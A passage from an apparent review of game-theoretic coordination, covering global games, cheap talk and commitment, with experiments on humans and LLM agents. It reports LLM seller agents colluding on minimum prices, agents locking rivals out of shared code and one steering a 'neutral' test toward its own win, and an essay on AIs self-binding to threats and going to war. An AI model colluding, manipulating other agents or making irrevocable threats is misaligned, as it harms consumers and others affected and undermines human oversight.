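The private-signal prompt may have led the model to recall a textbook solution. Private signals with uniform errors are the standard setup in papers on global games, which are probably in the training data, and some of the investors explicitly recognized the game as a global game. Anand and colleagues argue that their investors weren't retrieving known solutions, because investors who had memorized the answer would not have disagreed. That argument works when θ is known, but in the private-signal version all the investors agreed. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement if the prompt leaves out how the signals work, but they ran their alternative prompts only with θ known, so this is untested.

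The two prompts also give an investor different information about the others. The original prompt gives θ but doesn't mention whether the other investors know it, or that they are copies of the same model. An investor who receives it therefore knows the payoffs, but they may not be common knowledge. The private-signal prompt makes clear that the others receive signals too. A fairer comparison would add a sentence to the original prompt saying that all investors have received the same message.

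A version with a public signal would be a good test of recall. Global games theory predicts several equilibria when a public signal is precise enough, so using a single threshold there too would show that a model had merely learned to associate signals with one.

The tidiness of the belief categories may also partly reflect how the beliefs were sorted. A second LLM read each investor's reasoning, picked out the belief that decided its choice, and sorted these beliefs with the help of a list that already contained "focal point (efficient)", "focal point (safe)" and "uniform prior". The difference in actions doesn't depend on that list.

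Results with other models are mixed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, had fifty GPT-5 agents decide whether to join a shared project. An agent with private value *v* gets

$$v + \beta N - p$$

if it joins, where *N* is the number who join and *p* is the cost. The private values are spread evenly from 0 to 49. If β is below 1, the game has a single equilibrium, in which agents join when their value is above a threshold. GPT-5 agents without any history of play missed it. The typical error was 6.7 participants when β was 0.25 and 14.0 when β was 0.75.

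The agents reacted too weakly to the cost. When the cost rises by 1, some agents drop out, which makes joining less attractive to others, so more drop out. Each round has β times the effect of the one before, so the full effect is 1 + β + β² + …, which is 1.33 when β is 0.25 and 4 when β is 0.75.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First term only | 75% of the full effect | 25% |
| First two terms | 94% | 44% |
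| GPT-5 agents | 83% | 39% |

In both cases, the agents behaved as if they had followed the chain for between one and two steps, much like the people in the experiments that Baker and colleagues cite.

History helped when costs had been rising or falling steadily. With three earlier rounds to go on, the typical error fell to between 0.8 and 2.1 for β = 0.25, and to about 6 for β = 0.75. In one sequence where costs had jumped up and down, the error was about as large as with no history. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were extending trends instead of reasoning about each other. Their figures are less clear-cut, because history did help in another sequence without a steady trend.

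So LLM agents won't necessarily find an equilibrium, even when it is unique and their information is private. The games differ in several ways. For example, agents' values are independent in Liu and colleagues' game, whereas signals in the fund game all reflect the same θ. But the contrast in results makes the recall explanation more plausible, because Liu and colleagues' game looks less like the textbook case. The success in the fund game also comes from one 2025 model playing with copies of itself. Nobody has yet shown that newer models, or mixtures of models, would agree on the same cutoff.

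### How people play, and how Q-learning agents compare

Economists have run similar experiments with people. According to Yang, Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels found in 2004 that participants with public information settled on a single threshold for attacking a currency, although the theory allows several equilibria. These participants also attacked more readily than those with private information. A successful joint attack is the better outcome for the attackers, so public information seems to have moved people towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

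This counts against the idea that common knowledge makes behavior unpredictable, but it doesn't contradict the theorems, which leave open whether people will choose the same equilibrium every time. People appear to have shared an expectation about how to play, which the DeepSeek investors with a known θ lacked.

People don't always coordinate so well. Yang reports that in a 2023 experiment by Kim and Palfrey, pairs who knew the payoffs chose the same action only about 60% of the time. Both players chose the risky action in only 12% of cases, about a fifth of the cases where their choices matched.

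Results with private signals are also mixed. In experiments by Szkup and Trevino (2020), people did use thresholds, but not the ones theory predicts. In the currency game, more accurate signals should make players attack less readily. The average fundamental is well above the cost of attacking, so players with vague signals rely on that favorable average, and as signals improve, the threshold rises towards 36. People's thresholds didn't rise. Yang's Q-learning speculators raised theirs, as predicted, but by the wrong amounts. With poor signals, they would have earned more by attacking more often, and with very accurate signals, they sometimes attacked so readily that they lost money on average.

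Public signals had almost the opposite effect on Yang's agents from the one they had on people. With public signals, the agents attacked less readily, and their thresholds varied more between training sessions. One would expect this variation if several equilibria exist and chance decides which one the agents learn. It is the closest these experiments come to confirming Morris and Shin's warning about public information.

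Yang also replaced the signals with sunspots, which are random numbers unrelated to the payoffs, and the speculators sometimes used them to decide when to attack. This supports theories in which a shared but irrelevant event selects the outcome. It doesn't show that agents would prefer noise to useful information, because each speculator could observe only the random number.

### Stag hunts played once

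The fund game has thirty decision-makers. LLM agents do much better in the single-round, two-player games of *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, where each player knows that the other is a copy of itself. The paper reports results for 13 models in seven kinds of game, including the stag hunt. The experimenters rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't look like coordination.

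Scores run from −1 for the worst joint payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. In the stag hunt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, and two much smaller open models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9. The scores differ from the share of agents that hunted stag. With the payoffs of the running example, agents that each hunted stag 75% of the time would score 0, because mismatches reduce the joint payoff so much, and a score of 0.86 would require each agent to hunt stag about 97% of the time.

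These agents mostly chose the payoff-dominant outcome, which contradicts a simple prediction that LLM agents choose the safer option. The result is consistent with the global games argument, which doesn't apply to players who know the payoffs exactly. Most likely, the copies expected to make the same choice and so ignored the outcomes in which their choices differed. Nobody told the investors in the fund game that they were copies, which may be part of why they split. Repeating the test without telling the agents they are copies would show how much this information matters.

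The advantage may also fade in larger groups. In a coordination game between teams of two or three agents, most of the open models scored below 0. The best score with two actions was 0.13, and the same model scored −0.12 with three. The experimenters didn't run the two strongest models in the team games because of the cost.

It is hard to say how stag hunt play has changed from one generation of models to the next. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found coordination rates between 62% and 85%, with little difference between developers. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the coordination rates combine results from six games, including two stag hunts and matching pennies, in which one player wins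 by not matching. Most games also lasted ten or more rounds, so players could learn from earlier rounds.

Researchers sometimes assume an answer to the selection problem when they measure strategic ability. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the payoff-dominant action as the reference answer in its coordination games. On such a test, an agent that follows risk dominance will look like a weaker strategist whenever the two criteria select different actions.

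### Bank runs over several rounds

LLM agents are far less successful at coordinating when a run can build up over time. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tests seven models as simulated depositors, lenders and crowdfunding backers. In the basic version, the agents can't communicate, and they see the shared financial position with a one-round delay.

| Setting | Participants | What success requires | Failures |
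|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 15 depositors, 12 rounds | Enough depositors leave their money in | 77% |
| Debt rollover | 8 lenders, 7 rounds | Enough lenders extend their loans | 83% |
| Crowdfunding | 15 backers, 9 rounds of decisions | 14 pledges at the same time | 23% |

The bank would have survived if the depositors had left their money in. Payoff dominance therefore predicts these agents' behavior poorly, even though every depositor in a given run used the same model. Results also depended on the model. With four of the seven models, the bank failed in every run, though each model had only five runs in each setting.

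Part of the bank's trouble may come from the simulation's design. Each depositor reports a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation draws the action at random. If all fifteen report just 5%, there is a 54% chance that somebody withdraws in a given round. The withdrawal weakens the bank, and everyone sees this in the next round, which gives a cautious agent more reason to leave. This resembles the models in which occasional mistakes push a population out of a good equilibrium, except that here early withdrawals also change the payoffs by damaging the bank. Later withdrawals may therefore be sensible whatever equilibrium the agents expect.

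Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, used GPT-4.1-mini depositors who could read each other's posts on a simulated social network. They first compared the model with people in a laboratory experiment. Like the people, it moved towards the safer of two banks as the riskier one became more vulnerable, and early withdrawals became common mainly when the risk was high. In a simulation based on the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, 81% of uninsured depositors withdrew, as did 35% of insured ones. Insured depositors have little reason to care what the others do, so their withdrawals suggest that the agents were responding to more than their payoffs. More connections between a bank's depositors made runs faster and more likely even though the bank's finances were unchanged, which fits the view that shared information about other people's behavior helps determine the outcome.

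The study is less useful as a test of global games. Rajan and Ruaño report that the theory predicts near-universal withdrawal from Silicon Valley Bank. But they put the bank's fundamental at 0.93 and the threshold for withdrawing at 0.25, and with those numbers the theory predicts that almost nobody withdraws.

Fu and colleagues' crowdfunding result is the most encouraging of the group results. Although a project needed 14 of its 15 backers to succeed, 77% of projects went ahead. A backer whose project fails gets the pledge back and loses only what the money could have earned elsewhere, so pledging first carries little risk. Backers can also withdraw a pledge before the launch, and everyone can see the total grow. In these respects the game resembles Calcagno and colleagues' model, in which two hunters prepare their choices in public before a deadline and end up hunting stag. The model's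 theorem doesn't apply here, because there are fifteen backers and they all move at the same moments, but the result is similar.

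## Whether communication moves agents to the better equilibrium

Most of the LLM agents in the last section had to guess what the others would do. An obvious remedy is to let them talk first. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't commit the sender to anything or directly affect anyone's payoff. If Ann tells Ben "I will hunt stag" before they both choose, and Ben believes her, it seems that they should both hunt stag. The game theorists Joseph Farrell and Robert Aumann disagreed about whether Ben has any reason to believe her.

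### When a promise to hunt stag is credible

Farrell reasoned that if Ben believed Ann, Ben would hunt stag. Ann would then get 4 by hunting stag and only 3 by hunting hare, so she would want to do what she had said. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call such a message self-committing. On Farrell's view, Ben should believe it, and Ann can bring about the better equilibrium by announcing that she will hunt stag.

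Aumann replied in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) with a game in which the promise is self-committing but, he argued, worthless.

| Ann hunts | Ben hunts | Ann's payoff in Aumann's game | Ann's payoff in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 9 | 4 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 0 |
| Hare | Stag | 8 | 3 |
| Hare | Hare | 7 | 3 |

In Aumann's game, Ann wants Ben to believe that she will hunt stag, whatever she plans to do. Even if she has decided to hunt hare, she gets 8 if Ben hunts stag and 7 if he competes with her for hares. She therefore says "I will hunt stag" in either case, and Ben learns nothing from it. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the message is not self-signalling, because Ann would want Ben to believe it even if it were false.

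In the running example, Ann gains nothing by misleading Ben, because hare pays her 3 whatever he does. To see how much this matters, suppose that 60% of agents in Ann's position plan to hunt stag. If the other 40% say "stag" as well, Ben is still only 60% sure after hearing it, and he hunts hare in both games. In the running example, though, the hare hunters have no reason to say it. Even if half of them did, 75% of the agents who say "stag" would mean it, which is just enough for Ben to hunt stag. (In Aumann's game he would need to be 87.5% sure.)

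Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, show that Aumann's objection follows from ordinary equilibrium analysis once one player has private information. In their example, two firms decide whether to adopt new software. Adopting costs 90. It brings in 100 if both firms adopt and nothing otherwise. There is a one in five chance that firm 1's cost is 110 instead, in which case it will never adopt, and only firm 1 knows its cost. Each firm's payoff also changes by *x* if the other adopts. Without talk, firm 2 expects at best 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 from adopting, before counting *x*, so neither firm adopts.

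Now suppose firm 1 announces its cost first. If *x* is −1, a high-cost firm 1 prefers firm 2 not to adopt, so it tells the truth, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms adopt whenever firm 1's cost is low. If *x* is 1, a high-cost firm 1 would claim to have a low cost in order to gain 1, so firm 2 can't trust the announcement, and neither firm adopts in any equilibrium. Raising *x* from −1 to 1 therefore prevents joint adoption, even though it makes joint adoption better for both firms. The stag hunt used as the running example corresponds to the borderline case where *x* is 0. Telling the truth is still an equilibrium there, but a player who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by being honest.

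Farrell replied to Aumann in 1988 that it matters when Ann decides what to do. Aumann's objection is compelling if she chooses her action before her message. If she sends the message first, she may consider how Ben will respond to it before she chooses her action. When she expects him to believe her, hunting stag gives her 9 instead of 8, so making the promise can give her a reason to keep it.

### Why talk alone does not give a single prediction

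Even when nobody gains by lying, a round of talk doesn't eliminate the hare equilibrium. Suppose Ben ignores everything Ann says and hunts hare. Ann should then hunt hare, and it doesn't matter what she says. Since her words aren't connected to her plans, Ben is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin call this a babbling equilibrium and point out that one always exists. Talk also adds equilibria that differ only in language, such as one in which "hare" means stag. Lo (2007) likewise notes in *Language and Coordination Games* that a communication stage does not by itself make coordination the only prediction.

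Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd between people who share a language, because a listener normally starts from the usual meaning of a sentence and then asks whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Suppose it is common knowledge that listeners believe every message that is both self-committing and self-signalling. Then if two people want to eat together and don't mind which good restaurant they choose, one can name a restaurant, and every reasonable equilibrium gives both the best payoff.

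Other models yield efficient outcomes under different conditions. Jamison adds assumptions about which messages players find credible and how well they use the opportunity to talk. Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, keep only the equilibria that would survive another chance to talk and renegotiate. In those equilibria, players with private preferences never miscoordinate, and they choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one.

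In each case, the extra assumption determines which equilibrium is selected. Farrell and Rabin's version is close to Lewis's theory of convention, because a shared language is a convention. It is another way of reaching a single outcome that requires more common knowledge. LLM agents probably meet the language condition fairly well, since they learn from the same human languages. In the light-bulb game, models disagreed about whether "light on" meant cat or dog, but they would hardly disagree about what the word "cat" means.

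### What people do with promises

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested Aumann's argument with students in Barcelona. Players earned 90 points each if both hunted stag and 70 each if both hunted hare. If only one hunted hare, that player earned 80. The payoff for hunting stag alone varied, which changed how sure a player had to be that the other would hunt stag too. In the sessions with messages, one player in each pair first sent a written note saying which action they intended to take.

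| Payoff for hunting stag alone | Confidence required | Joint stag hunts without messages | With a one-way message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 21% | 84% |
| 10 | 83% | 13% | 88% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 17% | 86% |

Senders promised to hunt stag 95% of the time, and almost all of them did. Habit alone doesn't explain why they kept their word, because in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the other player does, 79% of senders promised to cooperate but only about one choice in ten was cooperative. Farrell's point about timing was also supported. When senders had to commit to an action on paper before writing the message, behavior became unpredictable and not very different from play without messages.

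Earlier experiments fit Aumann's argument better. Charness describes a game by Cooper and colleagues in which the safe action always pays 800 and the risky action pays 1,000 if both players choose it, so neither player gains by misleading the other. In the later rounds, pairs reached the better outcome 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player sent messages and 90% when both did. Clark and colleagues repeated the two-way version and compared it with a game in which a player who chooses the safe action earns 200 more if the other takes the risk. When both players announced the risky action, they chose it 96% of the time in the first game but only 50% in the second.

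Aumann seems to have been right that promises are less reliable when a player can gain by misleading the other, but wrong that they are worthless. Even in Clark and colleagues' second game, messages raised the share of risky choices from 19% to 42%. It isn't clear why Charness's students did so much better. It may be because their messages were one-way, or because a player who planned to hunt hare gained relatively less by misleading the other.

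### When the players prefer different equilibria

So far both players have agreed on which equilibrium is better. Suppose instead that the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent prefer different formats. Each gets 2 if both use the format it prefers, 1 if both use the other format, and 0 if they use different ones. If only the buyer's agent can speak, it names the format it prefers, and the supplier's agent does best to use it too. If both speak at once, they are likely to name different formats and still not know which one to use. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a sidewalk who keep stepping to the same side.

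Farrell (1987) found that communication improves coordination in games like this but doesn't guarantee it. Without messages, in the equilibrium that treats the agents alike, each chooses its preferred format with probability 2/3, so they match 44% of the time. With one round of simultaneous announcements, the agents follow the announcements if they agree and ignore them if they don't. In equilibrium, each agent announces its preferred format 80% of the time and the other agent's 20% of the time. The announcements agree in 32% of cases, and the agents match in 44% of the rest, so they match 62% of the time overall.

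More rounds give the agents more chances to agree, though arguing may use up much of the gain. But Farrell and Rabin cite a result by Rabin that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what they would get in the other's favourite equilibrium (here, 1), because a player can always give up and say "you choose".

### Public and private messages

With more than two agents, it matters who hears each message and who knows that they heard it. Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that when people want to take part only if others do, they need the message to be common knowledge. If Ann privately tells nine hunters that she will join, none of them knows what the other eight have heard. A post in a group chat that everyone reads avoids this problem.

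Private conversations can fail to produce coordination even when they give every agent enough facts. Suppose four agents can start a shared data service if at least three of them join. All four are willing, but each will join only if it is certain that at least two others will. They are arranged in a ring and can talk only to their neighbors, so Ann can talk to Ben and Dee but not to Cal.

Ann learns that Ben and Dee are willing, so she knows of three willing agents, including herself. But Ben talks only to Ann and Cal. For all Ann knows, Cal is unwilling, in which case Ben knows of only two willing agents and will stay out. The same goes for Dee, so Ann stays out. All four are in the same position, so nobody joins. If Ann, Ben and Dee could all talk to one another, those three would join even if Cal heard nothing, although this triangle has only three links and the ring has four.

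*Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) shows that a network helps people coordinate in exactly two ways. It lets those who join later know about those who join earlier, and it creates common knowledge within each group that joins at the same stage, which the ring network fails to do.

### LLM agents that can talk

The largest effect of messages on LLM agents comes from a four-player stag hunt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025). One group had an agent from each of the Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Without messages, none of them hunted stag. When each could first broadcast a single word, 96.7% of their choices were stag. Groups with two agents from each of two families hunted stag 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with them. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also went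 from no cooperation to perfect coordination.

The difference between the two kinds of group fits the earlier finding that models from one family share habits. It also suggests that a short message can substitute for shared habits. Agents from four developers needed only one word each to coordinate, presumably because "stag" means the same to all of them.

Talk was less useful when the agents' interests conflicted. In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's games, four agents put tokens into a shared pot, which is multiplied by 1.6, and can then pay to punish one another. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average earnings from 184 to 128. Other agents exploited and punished those that had signalled cooperation. When the pot was multiplied by 4 instead, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and earnings from 458 to 480. If the four agents share the pot equally, a contributor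 gets back 0.4 of each token in the first version and the whole token in the second. Keeping a promise to contribute therefore loses an agent tokens only in the first version, so Farrell's test would predict that talk can help in the second.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 19,200 pairs of agents running on four small models (7 to 9 billion parameters). Each pair played one of four games for ten rounds, with or without exchanging one-sentence messages before each round. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, Snowdrift (where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other) and Harmony (where cooperating is always best). The researchers presented each game in six ways, for example as a business or environmental problem.

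The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. On average, messages reduced this rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. In the stag hunt it fell by 38.7 percentage points, though Falcon, one of the four models, hardly changed. Across the four games, messages also raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, and raised average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round.

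Some of this improvement has little to do with selecting an equilibrium. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen-based agents changed their action in every round. They often did so even in Harmony, where there is no reason to stop cooperating. Messages seem to have stopped this switching, which was harmful in any game.

The stag hunt was also easy. Two cooperators got 5 each, a lone defector got 3, two defectors got 1 each and a lone cooperator got 0. An agent that plans to defect gains 2 by persuading its partner to cooperate, so Aumann's objection applies. But cooperating is the better choice whenever the partner's chance of cooperating exceeds one third, so the cooperative outcome is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. The experiment therefore shows little about whether talk can move agents to the payoff-dominant outcome when a different outcome is risk-dominant.

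A public message channel also reduced fighting in the two-agent version of the game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. The game ends as soon as either agent attacks. An agent does best by attacking alone, but both agents prefer lasting peace to attacking each other. Four models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, each played 20 games without the channel and 20 with it. The share of games that ended in an attack fell from 65% without the channel to 42.5% with it.

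The content of the messages can't explain most of this fall. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and nearly all the attacks came in the first (51 of 52 without a channel and 33 of 34 with one). The prospect of talking must have made agents more willing to wait. It mainly prevented mutual attacks, which fell from 27 to 7, while attacks by one side rose from 25 to 27. If neither agent attacked in the first period, they nearly always stayed at peace with or without a channel, so messages could add little. Some agents still used them to set rules. One GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without announcing it a round in advance.

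The better equilibrium for the agents may be worse for everyone else. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold the same product and set their own prices. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Farrell and Rabin had discussed a similar offer between firms, "I'll cut my output if you cut yours." It can be self-committing if the firms deal with each other repeatedly, but a firm would also like its rival to believe it when it's false, which would make the offer worthless under Aumann's argument. The agents colluded anyway. They didn't strictly need to talk, however, since they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list when Anthropic removed the channel.

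Communication doesn't reliably produce cooperation, even between similar agents. Anthropic reports that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which greatly reduced their rewards.

### False messages and partial networks

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested how agents respond when one of them lies, using the four-player stag hunt with one-word messages. Each agent gets 10 if all four hunt stag, a stag hunter gets 0 if anyone doesn't, and a hare hunter always gets 3. The researchers made one agent say "stag" and hunt hare in every round. The liar gained nothing by this, since it would get 3 for hunting hare anyway, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents choose to lie.

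The other three agents trusted the messages at first and hunted stag 98% of the time. After one betrayal that rate fell to 43%, and by the fifth round it was 38%. Because catching a stag takes all four agents, those who kept hunting stag could never succeed. Agents based on Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good and earned 2.42 per round on average. Those based on Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting stag and earned 0.45.

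In a second version, the liar kept its word half the time. If the other three had always hunted stag, they would have earned 5 per round on average, compared with the safe 3. Instead their cooperation fell from 97% in the first round to 48% in the fifth. All four hunted together in only 12% of rounds, and the honest agents earned 2.37. So some agents gave up too quickly in this version, though they had been too slow to give up when the liar was hopeless.

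El Mir and colleagues also restricted who could read whose messages, in groups without liars. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbors' messages. In a star, one central agent saw every message, and the others saw only the central agent's. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag.

| Network | Agents know the restrictions | Agents don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every message | 70% | 100% |
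| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Agents in the ring received the same number of messages in both columns, so missing information alone can't explain the collapse. El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents who know about the restrictions worry about the player they can't hear. Chwe's theory would predict this, because an agent in the ring has to consider both the agent opposite and whether its neighbors are worried about someone they can't hear.

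The payoffs don't make such caution inevitable. Hunting stag is worthwhile if there is at least a 30% chance that all three others will do it, and a "stag" message from both neighbors might be enough for that. The comparison is also flawed because the version without the restrictions left out the number of players as well, so an agent that saw two messages may have thought it had heard from everyone. That belief would be false but helpful, because agents who all hold it hunt stag together. Leaving out these details raised success from 70% to 100% even when everyone could see every message.

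*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studied larger disturbances in groups whose agents all used the same model. In the main setting, five agents speak in turn, and at least three must choose stag for the hunt to succeed. A program secretly reverses some agents' choices before the others see them. With one agent reversed, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time. With four reversed, it succeeded 12% of the time, although the agents' original choices would have led to success 78% of the time.

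The program changed the actions as well as the reports, so this result does not show that agents are robust to false messages. A reversed agent that appears to choose hare also counts as a hare hunter, so the public report is accurate about what matters for the payoffs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to corrupt the messages alone to measure the effect of misleading talk. Agents did respond to what they read. An agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the earlier reports were stag than if none were. Its choices also matched a simple threshold rule about 83% of the time. Under that rule, with the experiment's payoffs, an agent in the five-agent game chooses stag when at least about 39% of the reports so far are stag.

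### Agents with incompatible instructions

Agents outside the laboratory may not know that they are in a coordination problem until they encounter each other. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Under these instructions, the three could not all succeed. This resembles the conflict over data formats, because each agent prefers its own language but all do badly if they keep undoing one another's work.

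The agents had four hours, and in some runs they began leaving messages in files or in the notes attached to code changes. These agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then apologized for earlier interference, removed the harmful code they had written, agreed to stop and asked for a human to decide. Anthropic counts a run as a truce if all three agents agree to a resolution.

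In 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. More capable agents did not always reach a truce sooner. In some runs, Mythos agents first locked the others out and only later reversed this and negotiated.

Several groups of Mythos 5 agents chose between the languages on their own by agreeing to test the three versions and keep the fastest. The agent writing in Rust, a language known for speed, proposed criteria that looked neutral but would probably favor its own version. That version won, and the other agents gave up their original tasks. Agreeing on a test is more productive than each agent repeating its own favorite, because agents that would reject one another's proposals can still accept the same procedure. But part of the conflict then shifts to which procedure to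 use.

Anthropic didn't run a version in which the agents were unable to leave messages, so the experiment can't show how many truces communication caused. The models that talked most constructively may already have been more willing to compromise. Nothing forced the losing agents to accept the result of the speed test. They kept their word, but an agent deciding whether to enter such a contest would have had to rely on the others' promises.

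## Publicly verifiable commitments to an action or a payment

A promise to hunt stag leaves Ann free to hunt hare. She could instead do something that she can't undo and that Ben can check before he chooses. For example, a software agent might switch to the new protocol and delete its copy of the old one. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling with the point that such a commitment is an advantage only if the player can't reverse it and the other player reliably learns of it.

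### When one hunter moves first

Suppose Ann commits first and Ben sees what she has chosen. Working backwards from his choice gives a single outcome, in which both hunt stag. If Ann has committed to stag, Ben gets 4 from stag and 3 from hare, so he hunts stag too. If she has committed to hare, he gets 0 from stag and 3 from hare, so he hunts hare. Ann therefore expects 4 from committing to stag and 3 from committing to hare, so she commits to stag.

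Ben doesn't need any beliefs about what Ann expects of him, so there is no regress of beliefs about beliefs. Ann only needs to be 75% sure that he will see her choice and respond sensibly. The payoffs can be common knowledge throughout.

There is still a Nash equilibrium in which Ben plans to hunt hare whatever Ann does, and Ann hunts hare. But if she did commit to stag, Ben would get 1 less by carrying out this plan than by joining her. Game theorists exclude such plans by considering only subgame perfect equilibria, in which each player's choice is the best one after every move they might see. This requirement doesn't exclude the babbling equilibrium of the last section, because Ben loses nothing by ignoring empty words. Commitment also works in Aumann's game, where Ann's promise was suspect. Once she can't switch to hare, Ben gets 9 by hunting stag with her and 8 by hunting hare.

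In larger groups, one commitment may not be enough. If one of ten hunters commits and the other nine then choose simultaneously, those nine still face a stag hunt among themselves. If all ten instead commit one at a time in full view, the last hunter joins when the other nine have. The ninth can count on this and so joins when the first eight have, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

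### Racing to commit

In the earlier example of the buyer's and supplier's agents, each agent gets 2 if both use its favorite format and 1 if both use the other's. If the buyer's agent commits to its favorite, the supplier's agent does best by using that format too and getting 1. The agent that commits first therefore gets its preferred equilibrium, so each agent wants to commit first.

If both agents can commit before seeing the other's choice, they may lock in different formats. Suppose each agent either commits to its favorite format at the start or waits. If both wait, they play the original game without messages and earn 2/3 each on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability 4/7. Both commit about 33% of the time, and then the order fails. Each earns 0.86 on average, less than the 1 that a follower gets when only one agent can commit.

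*The Commitment Races problem*, an essay about advanced AI, argues that a race to make commitments first could be disastrous when the stakes are high. It considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences, and so give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect the victim to give in. In a game of Chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. "First" here depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from clock time. An agent adapts to the commitments it knows about, so it has a reason to make its own before it learns or thinks much more.

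In the essay's main example, two AIs each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Both take their standard for an excessive demand from bargaining theory, but the two standards differ slightly. When they meet years later, each makes a demand that the other classes as bullying, and they go to war.

One objection is that a capable AI would foresee this and choose a better commitment. According to the essay, however, each agent benefits from committing early, when it knows less, even though the agents would collectively benefit from learning more first. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. The essay's reply is that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, and that concern for reputation might restrain it less. The essay describes its claims as weakly held. The format game supports the basic mechanism but doesn't show how often real agents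 would commit so early.

Agents could avoid a collision by binding themselves to a public coin toss, which would give each 1.5 on average. But an agent that can commit before the other agrees to the toss would still rather commit to its own format and get 2. In the stag hunt, agents have no reason to compete to commit first, because the follower also gets 4 and hunters who both commit to stag don't collide.

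### When the follower might misread the commitment

Schelling's second condition is surprisingly strict. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the first mover's advantage. Huck and Müller's experiment uses a game close to Bagwell's example.

| Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
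| S | S | 4.80 | 2.40 |
| S | C | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| C | S | 6.40 | 3.20 |
| C | C | 3.20 | 4.80 |

If the players choose simultaneously, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both choose C. If the follower sees the leader's choice first, its best response is to match that choice. The leader then prefers S, which yields it 4.80 instead of the 3.20 it would get from C.

"Both choose S" is no longer an equilibrium if the follower sees the wrong choice 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader will choose S treats a report of C as an error and plays S anyway, so the leader could switch to C and earn 6.40. Bagwell proved that, however small the noise, the pure equilibria (those in which nobody randomizes) are exactly those of the simultaneous game.

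In a coordination game such as the stag hunt, both players hunting hare becomes an equilibrium again when reports of a commitment are noisy. Both hunting stag remains an equilibrium, because it is already one in the simultaneous game. If Ben is certain that Ann will hunt hare, he dismisses a report that she has committed to stag as an error, so she has no reason to commit.

This hare equilibrium is fragile because it requires Ben to be almost certain beforehand that Ann won't commit to stag. If reports are 99% accurate and he thinks there was a 3% chance that she would commit, a report that she has committed makes him 75% sure that she has, which is enough for him to join her. With 99.99% accuracy, an initial chance of 0.03% is enough. Better verification therefore helps, even though Bagwell's theorem applies equally to small and tiny errors.

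Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomize. In one such equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, the leader chooses S 99% of the time. A report of C is then equally likely to be true or an error, so the follower is indifferent and responds to it with S about 49% of the time. The risk that the follower responds with C is just enough to stop the leader from preferring C. Both players choose S about 98% of the time, close to the outcome without noise. Van Damme and Hurkens also show that a selection theory combining elements of Harsanyi and Selten's theory and Harsanyi's later one picks this equilibrium. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend part of the reply to larger groups. Except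 in games with special payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise has close counterparts when the noise is small.

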